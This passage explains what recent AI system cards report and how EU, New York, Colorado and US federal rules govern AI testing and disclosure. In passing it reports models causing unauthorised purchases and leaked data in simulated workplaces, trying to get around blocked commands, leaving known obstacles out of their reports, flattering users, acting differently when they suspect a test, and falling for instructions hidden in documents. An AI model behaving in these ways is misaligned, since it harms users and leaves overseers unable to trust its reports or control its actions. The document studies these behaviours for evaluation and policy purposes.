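The insurer can decide what to disclose about its questions, its grader and its assistant's failures. The companies that make the underlying models have had similar freedom. They publish most of their test results in system cards, reports that accompany a new model and describe its risks, tests and safeguards. Governments now require some of this evidence, but lawmakers have postponed or narrowed several of the rules.

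### What recent system cards contain

OpenAI published its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) in July, its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) in September and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) in November. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview in April and one for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September. The table lists some of the tests in these cards.

| Card | Quality | Test | Conditions |
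|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Factuality | Past ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged an error | Several levels of reasoning effort |
| GPT-6 Astra | Quality of health answers | HealthBench, marked against rubrics | Scores adjusted for length, no intervals in the table |
| GPT-6 Astra | Robustness | Fixed set of jailbreaks (prompts meant to defeat a model's refusals) | Model without production safeguards, 95% intervals |
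| GPT-6 Astra | Robustness | 1,810 attacks hidden in material an agent reads | Version with safeguards, no intervals beside the main figures |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Bias | Requests that touch on "bias and integrity" | Model, with further tests on claude.ai |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Factuality | Hard factual questions | No web search or other tools |

The GPT-5.6 card also has a section on first-person fairness, a test that compares ChatGPT's replies to users with different names. The robustness results mostly cover deliberate attacks, so the insurer can learn little from them about how the model handles customers' spelling mistakes.

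OpenAI's factuality test counts replies that contain any error and replies that repeat the error a user had flagged. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, and warns that error rates on the test are much higher than in ordinary use. In Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, criticised the card's account of the test, pointing out that it omits the number of test items, which readers need to work out an interval.

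Testing on questions that older models got wrong also favours newer models. In the insurer's test, version A missed 60 questions, and version B got 32 of those right. On those 60 questions alone, B would score 53% and A zero. On the 48 questions that B missed, A would score 42% and B zero. Their overall scores are only three points apart. OpenAI acknowledges this effect in its jailbreak results, which use prompts it designed to defeat earlier models. Its factuality test may be skewed in the same way if some of the flagged conversations came from the models being compared.

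Anthropic measured factuality differently. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of the Mythos Preview card, the model answered 60.1% of one set of hard questions correctly, was unsure about 12.9%, and got the other 27.0% wrong. Subtracting the wrong answers from the correct ones gives a net score of 33.1. These figures are more informative than accuracy alone, but they can't be compared with an error rate on conversations that ChatGPT users had flagged, so a buyer who reads both cards still won't know which company's model makes fewer factual errors.

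### How a scoring rule changed the winner

The GPT-6 Astra card's health results show why a card should give its scoring rule. HealthBench can reward long answers, since an answer that covers more ground has more chances to meet the rubric's criteria. OpenAI therefore adjusts the scores:

Adjusted score = original score − penalty × (average length − 2,000) ÷ 500

Length is measured in characters, and the penalty on the main version of the test is 2.99 points. An average length below 2,000 characters raises the score.

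| Model | Original score | Average length | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 58.7 | 2,285 | 57.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.4 | 2,313 | 56.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 56.9 | 1,760 | 58.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.6 | 1,764 | 57.0 |

GPT-6 Astra is third on the original scores and first after the adjustment for length. The adjustment is reasonable, because padding doesn't help patients, but the size of the penalty is a choice. OpenAI publishes both scores and the lengths, so a reader who prefers another penalty can recalculate the ranking. On HealthBench Professional, a version for clinicians, Astra is first with or without the adjustment.

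Cards can also contain mistakes. OpenAI revised Astra's HealthBench scores on September 22, nineteen days after publishing the card, because it had set up the earlier test incorrectly. Anthropic corrected its Mythos Preview card after one day, and among other changes removed a quotation from a different model. Both companies list their changes, which is good practice, but a buyer who had copied the first HealthBench scores into a comparison would have had to check the card again to learn of the revision.

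OpenAI warns that readers should generally not compare scores from older and newer cards, because its policies, graders and datasets change. In the GPT-6 Astra card, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around a blocked command in 5% of runs in the original test and 7.3% in a slightly updated one.

### Results for the model and results for the product

OpenAI runs many safety tests on the model without the filters and instructions that ChatGPT adds. These tests show whether the model itself behaves well, but they can exaggerate or hide differences that users would notice.

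One test put AI agents in simulated workplaces and counted harmful outcomes, such as unauthorised purchases or leaked data. Without extra instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol caused them in 18.8% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 3.4%. When OpenAI added the policy that users get by default, which tells the model when to ask for approval, the rates fell to 8.0% and 3.0%. Astra's rate was less than a fifth of Sol's without the policy but more than a third with it. The second pair of figures is the relevant one for a buyer of the finished product, which includes the policy.

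In June tests reported in its cards, Anthropic found that some of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5's responses about suicide and self-harm had become worse. It largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt on claude.ai, and said it was working on the problem in training for later models. The prompt change doesn't reach companies that use the API, so an insurer whose assistant ran on one of these models would have to test how it responds to a distressed customer.

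A model's name may not identify what a tester measured. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable's stronger safeguards complicated outside tests of an earlier version, Fable 5. Software screened each prompt for subjects such as cybersecurity and biology before it reached the model. In Anthropic's own apps, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered the flagged prompts, so a score from those apps describes what their users get but not what Fable 5 can do.

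Anthropic also required Fable 5's users to let it keep prompts and outputs for 30 days, so some evaluators withheld their private questions. An insurer that wants to keep its test questions secret should check a supplier's retention rules before the first test.

### Which decisions the results informed

OpenAI describes its published evaluations as "one part of our decision-making about model safety and deployment" (quoted in Tom's Guide, *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*). The cards document some decisions but rarely show how much a particular result influenced them.

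Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took a random sample of past ChatGPT conversations from users who allow such use of their data and had the new model rewrite the final reply in each. Software then labelled the replies for content that OpenAI's rules forbid. OpenAI forecast that forbidden sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies and that unacceptable mental-health responses would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. It decided to release the model after judging that the increase did not materially change its overall risk.

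This method is closer to real use than a list of difficult prompts. OpenAI also checked it by simulating GPT-5.5 on its own past conversations, and the simulated rates typically differed from the real ones by a factor of 1.2. But OpenAI treated a change as significant if chance would produce one that large less than 10% of the time, and did not correct for testing several categories, so one of the two changes could easily be due to chance. The card also doesn't include a rate above which OpenAI would have delayed the release, so outsiders can't tell whether 0.07% was close to it.

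Other results led developers to change their safeguards. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the November card, lists a drop in the models' resistance to jailbreaks among OpenAI's main findings. OpenAI responded by adjusting when the models refuse high-risk requests, which Mowshowitz describes as only a partial fix. The November models were also more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work, but OpenAI released them anyway.

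System cards are a poor guide to how often test results stop a release, because developers normally publish a card only for a model they have decided to release.

These tests can also miss problems. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o a few days after release because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company later said that its standard tests and user trials had looked good, though some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for flattery at the time. User complaints and later review, rather than a score in a report, led to the rollback.

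Tests may also become less informative as models learn to recognise them, because a model that suspects a test may behave better than it would in use. OpenAI reran internal coding tasks with several models and looked for signs of such suspicion in their reasoning. It found them in 8.83% of GPT-6 Astra's runs and 2.56% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, compared with 0.75% in the original work. As a partial check on GPT-6 Sol's results, OpenAI removed every task on which any of the three models had voiced suspicion. GPT-6 Sol still had about 37% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. This is reassuring, although a model could also recognise a test without mentioning it.

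A system card is most useful to the insurer for ruling models out. For example, a model that often follows instructions hidden in documents would be a poor choice for an assistant that reads customers' attachments. In the hidden-attack test, attacks succeeded at least once within 15 attempts in an estimated 8.5% of scenarios for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the insurer can't tell from these figures which model would explain a flood exclusion correctly.

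### Which rules are binding

The main legal requirements differ in what developers must measure and who gets to see the results.

| Rule | What it covers | Who sees the evidence | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Accuracy, robustness and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups | Deployers see the instructions, authorities can ask for the full file | Binding, but applies from December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 |
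| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Documentation for all, plus evaluation and risk assessment for the most powerful | Mainly the EU's AI Office | Binding since August 2025 |
| EU code of practice | How to meet the duties for general-purpose models | Mainly the AI Office | Voluntary |
| New York City's hiring law | Selection rates and impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity | The public | Binding, enforced since July 2023 |
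| Colorado's replacement AI law | Mainly notices and explanations | People affected by a decision | Due to apply from January 1, 2027 |
| US procurement memo | Vendors' documents on truthfulness and neutrality | The agency that buys the model | Binding on agencies, and on vendors through contracts |

Singapore's *Starter Kit* and NIST's drafts are voluntary, although a buyer can make them binding by writing them into a contract.

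### The EU's rules for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates an AI system mainly according to its use. Its list of high-risk uses includes sorting job applications, judging whether people can get credit, and assessing risk or setting prices for life and health insurance. Home insurance is not on the list, so the insurer's assistant would probably not be high-risk under this part of the Act, even though a wrong answer about flood cover could cost a customer a great deal.

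Suppose the insurer also sells health cover and builds a system that helps set its prices. Article 15 would require an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life, including resilience to errors and faults. The insurer would have to state the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. Article 13 also requires the instructions to describe circumstances that could lower the expected performance and, where appropriate, how well the system works for particular groups of people.

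Annex IV of the EU AI Act requires the developer's technical file to describe the test data and procedures, the metrics for accuracy and robustness, and any potentially discriminatory effects. The file must also explain why the metrics suit the system and include test logs and reports dated and signed by the people responsible. Article 9 requires developers to test against metrics and thresholds they defined beforehand, and Singapore's IMDA recommends something similar.

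These articles set no minimum accuracy and do not require developers to report confidence intervals or to count wrong and declined answers separately. An insurer could report 88% accuracy for a system like version B without disclosing that it gives more than twice as many wrong answers as version A. The requirement to justify the metric might expose this, but only if an authority asks for the file and reads it critically. Developers assess their own compliance for most of the listed uses.

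Technical standards are supposed to make "appropriate" more precise. A developer that follows a standard listed in the EU's Official Journal can presume that it meets the matching legal requirement. The European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for these standards in 2023, with an original deadline of April 2025. They missed it, and the first draft to reach public consultation, in October 2025, covered quality management rather than accuracy.

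The delay was one of the Commission's main arguments for postponing the high-risk duties, which were due to start in August 2026. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, moved the start to December 2, 2027, for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028, for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The postponement gives the standards bodies time to finish, but until the duties start, people who apply for jobs or credit have no right under these articles to expect a tested system.

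### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have separate duties under the EU AI Act because others can build many applications on their models. Since August 2025 they have had to document their models and give the companies that build on them information such as intended tasks, input formats and training data. The Act's list doesn't include error rates, so an insurer that builds on one of these models can't rely on the Act to get factuality results from its supplier.

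Developers of the most powerful models, which the Act classifies as posing systemic risk, must also evaluate those models, including with adversarial tests, and reduce the risks they find. The Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026.

The code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signatories send the AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk, and in many cases must bring in outside evaluators. Examples of rigorous testing in the code include using large enough samples and checking statistical significance.

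The chapter concentrates on severe dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and large-scale manipulation, and gives much less attention to everyday factual errors and unfair treatment. California's law on the largest models, which took effect in January 2026, also focuses on catastrophic risks. Such rules may produce better tests of dangerous abilities without giving the insurer any better evidence about its own application.

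### Bias audits for hiring tools in New York City

New York City has the longest experience with compulsory bias reports. Its Local Law 144 applies to employers that use automated tools to make or substantially assist hiring or promotion decisions. An independent auditor must examine the tool no more than a year before its use. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool.

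For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor must report impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. An impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. The law does not require ratios for age or disability. It also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply with the audit requirement.

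As with the insurer's fast-track recommendations, the ratio doesn't show how often the tool passes over people who deserve to be selected. A biased tool could have a reassuring ratio if it missed good candidates in one group but selected weak ones from the same group in their place.

In some cases an employer may also rely on an audit that used other employers' data. This helps a company that has not used the tool before, but the results may not hold for its own applicants.

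Compliance appears to have been low. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The missing reports don't prove that the other employers broke the law, because some may not have used tools the law covers. Employers can also decide for themselves that a tool doesn't "substantially" assist their decisions. Outsiders therefore usually can't tell whether an employer is exempt or breaking the law, a situation the researchers called "null compliance".

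A December 2025 audit by New York's state comptroller provides stronger evidence that enforcement was weak. The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The department relied largely on complaints and had received only two in about two years. Candidates would have had difficulty complaining because those who never saw a notice may not have known that a tool was involved.

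### Colorado's narrower law

Colorado's more ambitious AI Act of 2024 covered important decisions in areas including insurance, employment, housing and loans. Companies that used AI in such decisions would have had to complete a yearly impact assessment, including the system's known limitations and the metrics they used to judge its performance. The state's attorney general could have asked to see the assessment.

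Those duties never took effect. Legislators moved the start date from February to June 2026, then in May 2026 replaced the law with a narrower one due to apply from January 1, 2027. The new law relies mainly on telling people that an automated system is involved, explaining unfavourable decisions and offering human review of them. It appears to drop the yearly impact assessments. A customer whose claim the assistant held back might learn why, but neither the customer nor the state would automatically learn whether the assistant holds back valid claims more often from one neighbourhood than from another.

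Colorado also has an older law that lets the state's insurance regulator require tests for unfair discrimination when insurers use algorithms and outside consumer data. By late 2025 the regulator's detailed rules covered life, car and health insurance, but not home insurance.

### What US agencies ask of vendors

The US federal government sets requirements for language models through its purchasing rather than through a general law. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles". Under the first, truth-seeking, models should answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Under the second, ideological neutrality, they should not favour partisan or ideological positions. In December 2025 the White House budget office explained in memo M-26-04 how agencies should apply these principles.

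Agencies must get at least four things from a vendor: its acceptable-use policy; a model, system or data card; guidance for users; and a way for users to report outputs that break the principles. An agency that needs more evidence can ask about training, changes made by other companies in the supply chain, and evaluation results, including those from bias tests. The memo discourages agencies from demanding highly sensitive technical information, such as model weights.

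Under the president's order, a vendor that breaks the contract terms and doesn't correct the problem may lose the contract and have to pay for removing its model. But the memo doesn't specify a benchmark or a maximum error rate, so a vendor could probably meet the minimum with a card that describes its factuality test as briefly as OpenAI's September card does.

The neutrality principle is even harder to apply, because different tests of political slant give very different results for the same models. An agency could reasonably ask a vendor for results from several tests, along with the prompts and scoring rules. If it only asked whether the model was neutral, the vendor could choose the test with the most favorable result.

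### Whether reporting should be compulsory

Supporters of compulsory reporting argue that buyers can't compare products while each developer chooses its own tests. The 2026 system cards support this argument for factuality. Supporters also argue that people affected by a decision have no contract that lets them demand evidence. Unlike an insurer, which can refuse to buy from a secretive supplier, job applicants can't refuse a particular screening tool without giving up their chance at the job.

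Opponents reply that laws change slowly and can keep requiring a weak metric long after evaluators have abandoned it. OpenAI's experience gives this objection some support. The company believes that differences between leading models on HealthBench, which is little more than a year old, are close to being mostly noise. In its September card, OpenAI also dropped two older tests of hidden instructions because they were too easy for recent models. If a law required developers to report any of these tests, buyers would now learn little from the results about how the best models differ.

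Lawmakers can specify what a report must disclose instead of which benchmark it must use, so that the requirement stays useful after a benchmark goes out of date. They could require the number of test cases, the counts of right, wrong and declined answers, the exact version of the product, and an uncertainty interval. However, developers could then choose easy tests, which is a problem with the EU's rules. New York's rules instead require every audit to report the same ratio, whether or not it suits the tool.

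New York's record is also the main evidence for the complaint that compulsory reports become a box-ticking exercise. Employers could comply without making their tools fairer, and most of those in the 2024 study posted nothing. Supporters can answer that the city barely enforced the law and let employers decide whether it applied to them. The comptroller found 17 potential violations and the department found only one, which supports that explanation. The critics could still be right, because better enforcement would produce more reports but not necessarily better hiring. Neither investigation measured whether candidates were treated more fairly after an audit.

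Cost is a more serious objection for small companies. Resaro and Tookitaki spent about 150 hours on one test, and a broker with five employees might give up a useful assistant rather than pay for a similar test. The EU allows small companies to submit simplified technical documentation, but this does not make the tests much cheaper. Requirements could instead depend on the possible harm. A broker's chatbot that gives office hours would need very little evidence, whereas a tool that rejects thousands of job applicants should need a proper audit even if a small firm made it.

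Compulsory reporting could discourage companies from looking for problems. If an insurer must publish every difference it finds between customer groups, its lawyers may advise it to test fewer groups. A law can reduce this incentive by specifying in advance which groups to test and letting companies report exploratory tests to a regulator in confidence. The public would still see the required results, and the insurer could investigate whether an unexpected pattern was real.
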